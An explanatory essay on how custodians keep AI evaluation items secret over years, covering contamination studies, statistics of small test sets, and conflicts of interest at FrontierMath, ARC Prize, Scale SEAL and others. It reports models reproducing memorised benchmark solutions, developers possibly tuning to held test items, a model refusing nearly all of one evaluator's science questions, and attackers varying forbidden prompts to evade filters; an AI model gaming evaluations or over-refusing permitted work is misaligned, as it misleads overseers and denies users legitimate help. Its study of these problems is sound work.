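# Keeping AI Test Questions Secret for Years: Custody, Decay and Trust

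## What is a private evaluation set, and why keep one for years?

Developers and researchers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can download most benchmarks. A private evaluation set, or private set for short, is a benchmark whose questions are hidden from the public and from the developers of the models being tested. At least some of the questions in the mathematics test FrontierMath and the puzzle test ARC-AGI are hidden in this way.

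To measure how much better the models of 2036 are than the models of 2026, someone has to give both generations the same questions, or questions of the same known difficulty. The questions have to stay hidden for the years between, which is harder than hiding a test for one afternoon.

### A test of 300 items

Suppose a small institute wants to measure how well AI models find mistakes in company accounts, and to still be measuring it in ten years. It pays accountants to write 300 items. An item is one question or task with its answer and scoring rule. Here, each item is a page of accounts with one wrong line, the number of that line, and a rule that gives one point for naming that line and none for any other answer.

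The institute is the custodian, which means it holds the items and decides who may use them. It publishes what the test measures and how the scoring works but keeps the items themselves private, as Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The institute also publishes five extra items as samples, chosen so that they do not resemble the hidden ones too closely. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model can overfit even to items it has never seen if the public ones are similar enough.

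*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists several levels of access between fully open and fully closed, including publishing the questions without the answers. Withholding only the answers would do little to protect the accounts test, because a developer can also hire accountants to work them out.

So all 300 items stay in the building. The institute picks 50 at random and locks them away as a reserve set, meaning items that no model has yet processed. The other 250 are for regular use.

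In the first year, the institute tests a model whose developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Staff copy the weights to the institute's own computer, disconnect it from the network and run the 250 items, so nobody outside learns anything about them. In the second year, they test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, so they have to send the 250 questions to that company over the internet. The items are now a semi-private set, which means they are unpublished but have gone to outside companies' models, and those companies may have recorded them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, uses the term this way. It accepts that its semi-private tasks may leak over time, even though it requires zero data retention, a provider's undertaking not to store the prompts and answers it processes.

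Later, test items or close copies of them may get into a model's training or its developer's tuning, which is called contamination. The institute may never find out. In the tenth year, when dozens of models have answered the 250 items, the institute unlocks the reserve and runs the newest model on the 50 questions that no model has been given before. If the model does much worse on those, the institute has reason to distrust its score on the 250.

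### Why published items stop working

The easier alternative is to publish everything on the first day, which lets other researchers check the items and reproduce the scores. But text on the web ends up in training data, and people post solutions as well as questions. According to *M-GATE* (2026), developers and auditors can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it, and the risk grows as a benchmark ages.

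SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, shows how severe this problem can be. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or exact details of the task text. Gemini 3 Flash produced both for one task when given only its identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the grading tests require a parameter with a particular name, which the task text never asks for. The model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test.

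Nobody outside the company can inspect the training data of most commercial models, so researchers have measured the effect of such exposure by leaking test questions on purpose. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four open models on the public wording of a hundred test questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording, relative to questions they had not leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used questions whose answers a model must have learned because it cannot work them out. Exposure raised scores by between 3.2 and 10.7 points in two open models, and nearly all of the gain remained when the questions were paraphrased.

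In contrast, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that rewording the problems eliminated the whole gain from a leak. They trained small models from scratch on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test, and scores climbed steeply at around 100 copies. The most likely reason for the disagreement is model size. Their models had at most 344 million parameters and scored close to zero without the leak, so they could score only by reproducing a solution word for word. The models in *CleanScore* could already do some of the arithmetic. If so, a custodian who discovers a leak cannot make the items usable again by rewording them, at least for capable models.

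There is good evidence that contamination matters less than all this suggests. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 openly released models on four well-known public benchmarks, once using the original items and once using paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Paraphrases are a weak check, given the 19 points in *CleanScore*, but the rank correlation was still 0.972 with newly generated items that had never been public. *GIM* (2026), a test with a public and a private part, also gave almost the same ability estimates on both parts for 47 model configurations, with a correlation of about 0.97.

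Xiao and Cheng tested older models, including Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, and newer ones might behave differently. Still, a public test is probably good enough for someone who only wants to know which model is best this month. It is less suitable for a ten-year record. Xiao and Cheng attribute the stable ranking to contamination raising all the models' scores by similar amounts. A shared increase doesn't affect the ranking, but it looks like progress when scores are plotted over time.

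### Why the same items

Writing fresh items every year would avoid most of the contamination, but it would make scores from different years hard to compare. If models score 50% on the 2026 items and 80% on the 2031 items, the models may have improved or the accountants may have written easier pages. Matching difficulty is hard even for experienced test makers. ARC Prize says that its public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones in the first version of ARC-AGI, where it allows for a gap of up to 10 points, and harder in the third, where it allows for up to 15.

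A custodian can replace some of the items and keep the rest. Suppose that in the fifth year the institute retires 100 of its 250 working items and writes 100 new ones. The remaining 150, called anchor items, appear in both versions of the test, so the institute can use them to put scores from the two versions on one scale. This is called linking. If a model gets 80% on the anchors and 70% on the new items, the new items must be about ten points harder, and the institute corrects later scores for the difference.

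Now suppose that ten of those 80 points came from a leak and that the new items were exactly as hard as the old ones. The correction then adds ten undeserved points to every later score on the new items, including the scores of models whose developers never saw a leaked item. Xiao and Cheng describe contamination in these terms. Linking assumes that two equally able models have the same chance of getting an anchor right, and a leak breaks that assumption for a model that memorised the anchor. The anchors therefore have to stay unchanged and secret.

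### Whose computer runs the model

Keeping the questions secret while testing an open-weight model mostly takes ordinary care, because the custodian can run the model where the questions are kept. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* describe a similar arrangement, in which the US standards agency tests volunteers' models on unseen data inside its own sequestered environment.

A closed model runs on its owner's machines, and customers reach it through an interface called an API. To test the model, the custodian has to send the full text of each question to the owner's server in a form the server can read. The custodian marks the answer against a key that never leaves the institute, but a copy of the question may remain in the owner's logs. Truong and colleagues point out that a pupil sitting a school examination is unlikely to remember many of the questions, whereas a model's owner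 can store an exact copy of every question sent through the API.

The model's owner has secrets to protect as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. The owner will not hand over weights that were expensive to train and that a competitor could copy, and the evaluator does not want to hand over the test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's side. Google DeepMind (2026), writing as a developer, says that historically either the evaluator gave up the prompts or the developer gave up the weights. Enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read, are one attempt to avoid that choice.

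Without such a device, a custodian has to choose between keeping the questions secret and testing closed models. ARC Prize scores its competition on a fully private set with no internet access, which excludes every model that runs behind an API. The accounts institute could do the same and keep its 250 items secret for a decade, but it would have no scores for closed models, which may be the ones its readers most want to know about. It therefore keeps a reserve set, so that it can expose some items to closed models now and keep others secret for later.

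### How much 300 items can tell

The 300 pages of accounts are a sample of all the pages the accountants might have written. A different 300 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard measure of this sampling error for items marked simply right or wrong:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. At 80% correct, p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 300 items and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. With 50 items it is 5.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score.

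| Items | Standard error at 80% correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 250 | 2.5 points | 75% to 85% |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 75.5% to 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

This limits what the institute can learn in its tenth year, when it wants to compare a score on 250 used items with a score on 50 reserve items. The errors of the two scores combine (as the root of the sum of their squares) to about 6.2 points, so the gap has to reach about 12 points before it can be distinguished from chance. Every effect Singh measured was smaller than that. A reserve of 50 items would reveal a large leak but could easily miss a moderate one.

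A second reason to keep items stable is that two models are easier to compare when both answer the same ones. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 300 items, their scores need to differ by about 6.4 points before the difference is convincing. On the same 300 items, some of the chance variation cancels out because the same pages tend to be hard for both models. If the correlation between their item scores is 0.5, the threshold under Miller's formula for paired comparisons falls to about 4.5 points, the same gain as doubling the number of items.

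In Miller's worked example, a test needs 969 items to detect a three-point difference four times out of five, under fairly favorable assumptions. Few expert-written tests are that large, because the items cost too much. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and say FrontierMath has around 300 problems.

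Bowyer and colleagues also warn that the simple formula understates the uncertainty in small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is clearest when a model gets all 50 reserve items right, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the score has no uncertainty. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 93% to 100%.

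### What can go wrong in ten years

Items can leak, whether through a provider's logs or through a person who had access to them. They can also become less useful with repeated use, even if nobody reads them, because a developer who gets a score after each attempt can use those scores to tune the next model. Some items will turn out to have a wrong answer in the key or to depend on an accounting rule that has since changed. The institute may close or run out of money, and the items may then be lost or pass to someone with a stake in the results. Outsiders, who cannot read the items, may not believe the scores.

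## Who holds secret test items now?

The accounts institute owns its 300 items, employs the only people who can read them, pays for them and decides which scores to publish. Few real custodians can do all of this. Expert questions are expensive, and the companies best able to pay for them are often the ones whose models will take the test. Five well-known tests divide these roles differently.

| Custodian and test | Who owns the items | Who else can read them | Who pays | Who publishes scores |
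|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI, for most items | OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for its own models |
| ARC Prize Foundation, ARC-AGI | The foundation | Nobody by right, but companies' servers receive the semi-private tasks | Donors, including AI companies | The foundation |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | The consortium | Developers, for practice items only | Member organisations | The consortium |
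| Scale AI, SEAL | Scale AI | Nobody by right | Scale AI, which sells training data to developers | Scale AI |
| NIST, face recognition tests | US government | Nobody | US government | NIST |

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that tracks progress in AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

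On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Over the following month it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had copies of most of them. An Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not known. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then apologised and said the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure.

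Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes who owns the benchmark's problems and who may see them. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for all but 50, which form a holdout set. It would receive only the statements for those 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

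Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepts that it should have told them more systematically.

OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, on its own copy of the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on the holdout set, which it was still writing.

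Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not train on the problems. Even a written agreement of this kind would cover only part of the risk. A developer with a hard test and its answers can run each experimental version of a model on it and keep the changes that raise the score. The test then shapes the model without entering the training data, and competitors without a copy cannot do the same. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

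The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout was close to worthless. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, his response, argues that since Epoch's mathematicians can solve the 50 problems, OpenAI can pay other mathematicians, or even the same ones, to solve them. Other developers would not get the problem statements in advance. Glazer had said that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer replied that in a winner-take-all market, a false claim only has to survive until the company has an unbeatable lead. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

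Romer was right about the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. At two days each, 50 problems would take 100 days of work, a small expense for OpenAI. He was too pessimistic about access in general, since Epoch has continued to test OpenAI's models and had access to GPT-5.4 before its release.

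Epoch AI also changed the arrangement for its next batch, Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch made two public and kept 20 as a private holdout. OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of those 20 on file, but its servers receive the statements whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model, so the holdout is semi-private.

### Do OpenAI's models do better on the problems OpenAI has?

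If OpenAI had gained an advantage from its copies, its models should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several models, including GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Among the original 290 problems, known as Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems but not their solutions.

| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
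|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (either of two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results published in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro as statistically significant.

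These results offer only limited reassurance, because with just 53 held-out problems Epoch cannot rule out a substantial advantage. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones, which is the direction an unfair advantage would produce. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 5 points in favor of the held-out problems to 25 points in favor of the others.

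In Tier 4, all three models instead did better on the held-out problems. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7%. These results are not independent, because the models solved many of the same problems. Having the solutions to 28 problems cannot make a model better at the 20 held-out ones. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems are easier.

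But if the held-out problems are easier, the comparison is a poor test for overfitting. Suppose the 28 problems are 40 points harder for a model that has had no contact with them, and OpenAI's access raises its model's score on them by ten points. The model would still score 30 points higher on the held-out problems, so the comparison would not reveal the advantage.

A better check would use a model from a developer that has never had access to the problems. If a Google model also did 30 points better on the held-out part, difficulty would explain the whole gap. If it did 40 points better, OpenAI's models would appear to have an unexplained ten-point gain on the problems OpenAI has. Epoch has run Google's models on FrontierMath, so it may already have most of the data, though 48 problems are too few to detect a ten-point difference reliably.

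The question may not matter for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that figure covers the held-out problems, the model must also have solved nearly all of those, and OpenAI's copies of the other problems cannot explain that result.

### What Epoch discloses now

Epoch now states on its FrontierMath results page that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. This notice still applies to the current 338-problem version, which Epoch released in June 2026 after correcting many errors.

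Epoch AI lists the rest of its income on a separate page, *Funders*. Most of this comes from donations, the largest being $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026, but gives no amounts. Epoch promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement about access to data. It also says it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

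For a later project, a collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. The terms on its *FrontierMath* page for that project commit it to offering everyone the same access, with no exclusive deals, so a developer can no longer buy something its rivals cannot. This works well for unsolved problems because they have no answers to leak. Selling every developer a copy of an ordinary secret test would also be fair, but it would ruin the test.

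### Donations from the companies being tested

The ARC Prize Foundation also takes money from AI companies, but as donations. Its *Official Testing Policy* gives donors no access to the private or semi-private tasks and no say over what the foundation tests, how it tests or when it publishes. The foundation names all its donors. It applies the same rules to gifts in kind, such as free use of a company's models. These gifts matter to a small nonprofit that caps the cost of each test run at $10,000.

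The policy also requires board members and staff to disclose any personal interest in a company whose models the foundation tests, including shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that company or publishing its results. An outside academic panel reviews the policy.

On paper, this arrangement has far fewer conflicts of interest than the original FrontierMath one, because no developer owns the tasks or can demand to see them. But while a board member with shares in a company can recuse themselves from decisions about it, the foundation cannot do the same when the company is a donor. If a single developer came to provide a third of the budget, staff might feel pressure to favor it even if nobody asked them to. Naming the donors helps outsiders notice when a company has become important to the foundation, especially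 if the amounts are public too.

The foundation also decides which models to test. It generally requires a commercial provider to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has to build models that are good at more than one benchmark. A smaller company without an open-source system may therefore find it hard to get an official score, however good its model is.

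Neutral custodians also have nonfinancial ties to developers. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling it the best model the foundation had ever tested. The model's scores support the praise, and the foundation's donation policy does not forbid it. But the policy does not cover the early access and publicity that a custodian gets from the companies it grades.

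### A consortium of companies

MLCommons is an industry consortium whose members include Google, Meta and other companies that build AI models. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chat model gives unsafe replies to prompts on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. The prompts are in three sets. Developers can use the practice set to find and fix problems in their models. MLCommons hides the official set, which determines a model's grade, and holds a third set in reserve.

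The practice set gives developers prompts they can legitimately use, so they have less reason to seek the official ones. The custodian can also compare a model's results on the two sets. If the model is much safer on the practice prompts, its developer has probably tuned it to them.

Shared ownership gives competitors a reason to watch each other, an advantage that neither Epoch nor ARC Prize can offer. Google has strong reason to object if Meta sees the official prompts early. The two companies have less reason to object to something that suits them both, such as a lenient passing grade or the omission of a hazard that all their models handle badly. A consortium is therefore probably better at protecting the items than at making sure the test is hard enough.

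### When the examiner also sells the textbooks

Scale AI sells developers questions, model answers and ratings by human experts for training their models. Scale also runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards that rank models on hidden questions in areas such as coding and mathematics.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses this conflict, pointing out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale while Scale was ranking their models. A company in that position has a financial incentive to choose test questions that suit its clients, because their high rankings make its training data look good.

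They also argue that the rankings can be biased even if everyone is honest. The same company writes both the training questions and the test questions, so the two may be similar, which would give a client's model an advantage over a competitor's. The same experts may also write the training answers and later judge the models' replies, and a model trained on their answers will tend to write the way they like.

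Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with language models in place of human experts. GPT-4o played the staff of one data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of another. The two had nearly equal ratings on a public leaderboard at the time, so neither was clearly more competent. Each answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (Model A) and another on Claude's (Model B), and had GPT-4o and Claude compare the new models' replies to 805 questions.

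| Judge | Preferred Model A (trained on GPT-4o's answers) | Preferred Model B (trained on Claude's answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The two models are level according to one judge, but Model B is well ahead according to the other. Changing the judge lowers Model A's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head results, by 44 points, from 1003 to 959. That is a large change, since people in the field pay close attention to differences of 5 to 20 points on the best-known public leaderboard.

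The paper calculates a separate "self-bias" for each judge. It takes the votes a judge gave to its own pupil, subtracts the votes the other judge gave to that pupil, and divides by the sum of the two:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 12.9%

Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 10.5%

The data do not support Bansal and Maini's conclusion that both judges are biased, GPT-4o slightly more. Both numerators are 93, and they have to match because each judge cast 803 votes, all for either Model A or Model B. The formula therefore counts a single disagreement between the judges twice. Claude may have favored the model it had trained while GPT-4o was fair. It is equally possible that Model B was better and GPT-4o underrated it. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a third judge that had trained neither model.

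The disagreement is far too large to be chance, so the choice of judge can change the ranking. How far this applies to SEAL is less certain. Earlier research had found that language models recognize and prefer their own writing, and human experts may be less partial. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in the SEAL rankings of the time. The problem also depends on the type of item. In the accounts test the right answer is a line number, so the marking doesn't depend on a judge's taste. An examiner that also sold training data could still favor clients by choosing pages like the ones it had sold them.

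In Scale's defense, Truong and colleagues report that the company has specialists write and review each test, publishes its methods, excludes models that may already have seen the prompts through an API, and plans outside review. The first three help with quality and leaks. Only outside review would do much about the conflict of interest, and only if the reviewers could compare the test questions with the training data Scale has sold.

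Bansal and Maini mainly recommend that different organizations train and evaluate models. Failing that, they suggest that evaluators set up the kind of internal barrier that financial firms put between departments, and publicly disclose their financial ties to the companies they rank. Disclosure would have become more important for Scale in June 2025, when Meta, whose Llama models had appeared on SEAL, bought 49% of the company.

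### Tests that governments hold

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software for many years. A company submits its algorithm, and NIST runs it on images that no company has seen, using the same data and equipment for everyone. Truong and colleagues say that NIST often keeps the images secret even after a round of testing ends, which lets it reuse them.

NIST keeps the images secret but publishes a lot about the results. Its reports give error rates for each product, such as how often it mistakes two different people for the same person (a false match) or fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person (a false non-match). NIST also reports how errors vary between demographic groups. Any company can enter, and NIST sells no competing product. Truong and colleagues consider NIST's test the most trusted of the private tests they compare, but note that outsiders see few details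 of the tasks.

NIST owes much of its success to face recognition companies handing over their software, so the images never leave the building. That success doesn't show that a government agency should hold every secret test. An agency testing closed language models would have the same difficulty as Epoch or ARC Prize, because it would have to send its questions to the developers' servers. Public ownership would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but the server logs could still record the questions.

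Government tests often contain material that nobody could publish anyway, such as NIST's images of real people. Outside government, Stanford's HELM project publishes nearly everything but withholds some medical items to protect patients.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, holds test items that could themselves do harm. The details in a question about making a pathogen more infectious reveal some information, and the marking guide reveals more. In May 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported how five models did on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. It published neither the questions nor the names of the models.

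The accounts institute can therefore release its items when it retires them, and outsiders can then check whether the questions were fair and the answers correct. A custodian of questions about pathogens can never release its items. It can show them to a few cleared experts, but everyone else has to rely on what those experts say.

### Who decides what the public hears

A custodian may keep its items perfectly secret and still mislead people if someone else chooses which scores are published. For example, Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Meta reportedly published only the best result. With that many attempts, one version is likely to do well partly by luck.

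OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch's contract gives it no veto over Epoch's results. ARC Prize gives itself 30 days to publish results after a test or, for an unreleased model, after the model's release. No sponsor can extend this deadline. But the 30 days never start if the developer decides not to release the model, and a disappointing score might be one reason for that decision.

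Evaluators who need confidential information from a developer are in a weaker position. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, let OpenAI review its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The two informally understood that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR (2026) says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

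## How do secret items leak?

By the time the accounts institute gets its first score, many people have handled its 300 items. One accountant wrote each page and another checked it. Staff stored it, and software sent it to a company whose servers had to read it. Any of these people or companies could have kept a copy. A developer can also get some of the benefit of a leak without a copy, by training a model on tasks that resemble the hidden ones. Scores reveal a little information too, but that problem comes from repeated use and can arise even when every item stays secret.

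### Writers, vendors and staff

A confidentiality agreement forbids experts to share the test questions they write, but it does little to stop them from reusing the ideas. Suppose an accountant writes a question with an error hidden in the exchange rate of a single invoice. A year later, a training-data company hires the same accountant to write exercises, and the accountant reuses the trick with different numbers. Probably only the accountant could notice. Test makers and training-data companies want the same experts, so this may well happen more often than theft.

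An item can also leak before the custodian receives it. A hidden test has to be hard for current models, so a conscientious writer may paste a draft question into a chatbot to see whether it fails. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its consumer plans. The chatbot's provider then has the only other record of the conversation, and no reason to recognise that it contains a test question. The institute could avoid this by giving its writers an open-weight model on an office computer.

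Companies that supply expert-written questions have had security failures. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept material about its work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. In spring 2026 Mercor, which hires experts to write data for AI companies, confirmed a breach connected to a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for sending prompts to different companies' models. Evaluators also use such tools, and malicious code in one could read every test item sent through it. Journalists revealed the problem at Scale, so a custodian that buys items should not rely on the vendor to notice a leak first. It can at least require the vendor, by contract, to report breaches.

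An employee of the institute could email all 300 items in one attachment. The institute can limit how many items each employee opens and log every opening. The log helps only if someone other than the person copying the items reads it, and it won't show that someone photographed a screen. Employees who leave may also go to work for a developer, and they will remember what kinds of error the test contains. If each employee's copy has a small harmless difference, such as a changed invoice number, the custodian can trace a leaked page to the copy it came from.

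### What a model's provider can keep

After a provider's server answers a question, the provider can delete the text or log it for fixing faults, catching abuse or training. Under zero data retention, the provider promises to delete the text, but a custodian cannot check from outside whether it does. Only the provider's own staff, or an auditor with access to its systems, could notice a breach.

The promise may also cover less than its name suggests. Willing (2026) advises business customers, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, to ask whether it extends to logs, metadata and safety signals, and whether any human can see the content. A custodian needs the same answers, possibly from more companies than it expected. When the maker of an open-weight model offers no API, ARC Prize Foundation tests the model through another public provider. Many outside teams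 that ask the foundation to verify an open-source system on the semi-private tasks use rented machines. The foundation therefore reads their code before running it, to check that it doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown services.

A provider's log is less useful than a stolen test because it lacks the answer key. For the accounts test, an accountant could work out the answers in a few weeks, or perhaps in an afternoon with a stronger model.

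How often an item appears in the training data also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed copies of a mathematics test into ordinary web text and found that scores climbed steeply only at around 100 copies. But even a single copy let their small models predict the test's text better than any amount of training without the test would, according to the researchers' fitted curve. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, and long solutions were much harder to memorise than short ones.

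A single logged copy that ends up in a huge training set by accident would therefore probably do little for a small model. This is only limited reassurance for the accounts institute. Its answers are line numbers, which are about as short as answers can be, and larger models generally memorise more from fewer repetitions. Each evaluation may also send the items several times. ARC Prize, for example, often repeats a test at different reasoning levels. A developer that deliberately tuned a model on logged questions could repeat them as often as it liked.

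### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, with extra safeguards against misuse. From that day, it kept every prompt to these models and every answer for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) explains that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. The rule also applied on other companies' cloud platforms.

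Anthropic argued that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect the pattern. The company said that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if automated systems flagged it, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. Anthropic would delete everything after 30 days, except flagged material and anything it was legally required to keep. Forrester adds that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data.

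ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their proprietary prompts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had evaluated the model before its launch. Vals AI, which runs both public and proprietary tests, published scores.

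Stored test questions can leak even if the company holding them is honest. An intruder can steal them, a court can demand them, or an employee can put them in the wrong place. ARC Prize reduced these risks by refusing the new rule, which would have let Anthropic store its tasks. Under zero retention, there should be nothing left to steal an hour later. Refusing may not have given much protection against a dishonest company, since one willing to break a promise not to train on the tasks could just as secretly break a promise not to store them. The foundation also had to consider other providers, any of which could have asked for the same exception.

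The 30-day limit was firmer for some tests than for others. The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. If the system that marks conversations for longer storage is similarly sensitive, Anthropic could keep harmless science questions well beyond 30 days. ARC Prize's grids of colored squares are much less likely to be marked.

A custodian could have kept the stored copy out of Anthropic's hands by using Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, where the data stays with the platform's owner. However, Google builds models that compete with Anthropic's and that ARC Prize also tests, so using Google's platform could have given a copy to another developer.

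Digital Applied (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, because of US export-control requirements. The model later returned with the retention rule still in place.

Anthropic changed its approach when it launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but they send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the prompts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

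Commercial pressure seems to have brought this about. Willing reports that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that a month earlier OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, predicting that Anthropic would change its policy once it saw the effect on revenue. Anthropic credits more than 100 customers, many of them banks, and mentions no test custodians. A small nonprofit with a secret test may get the terms it needs only when much larger customers want them too.

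The terms also remain less secure than someone keeping questions secret for ten years would like. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period for the Fable models, including Fable 5.2 from November, is still at least 30 days. The zero-retention option is temporary, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. It covers eligible customers' "own internal business applications", which may or may not include running a benchmark for publication.

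ARC Prize did eventually test the models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

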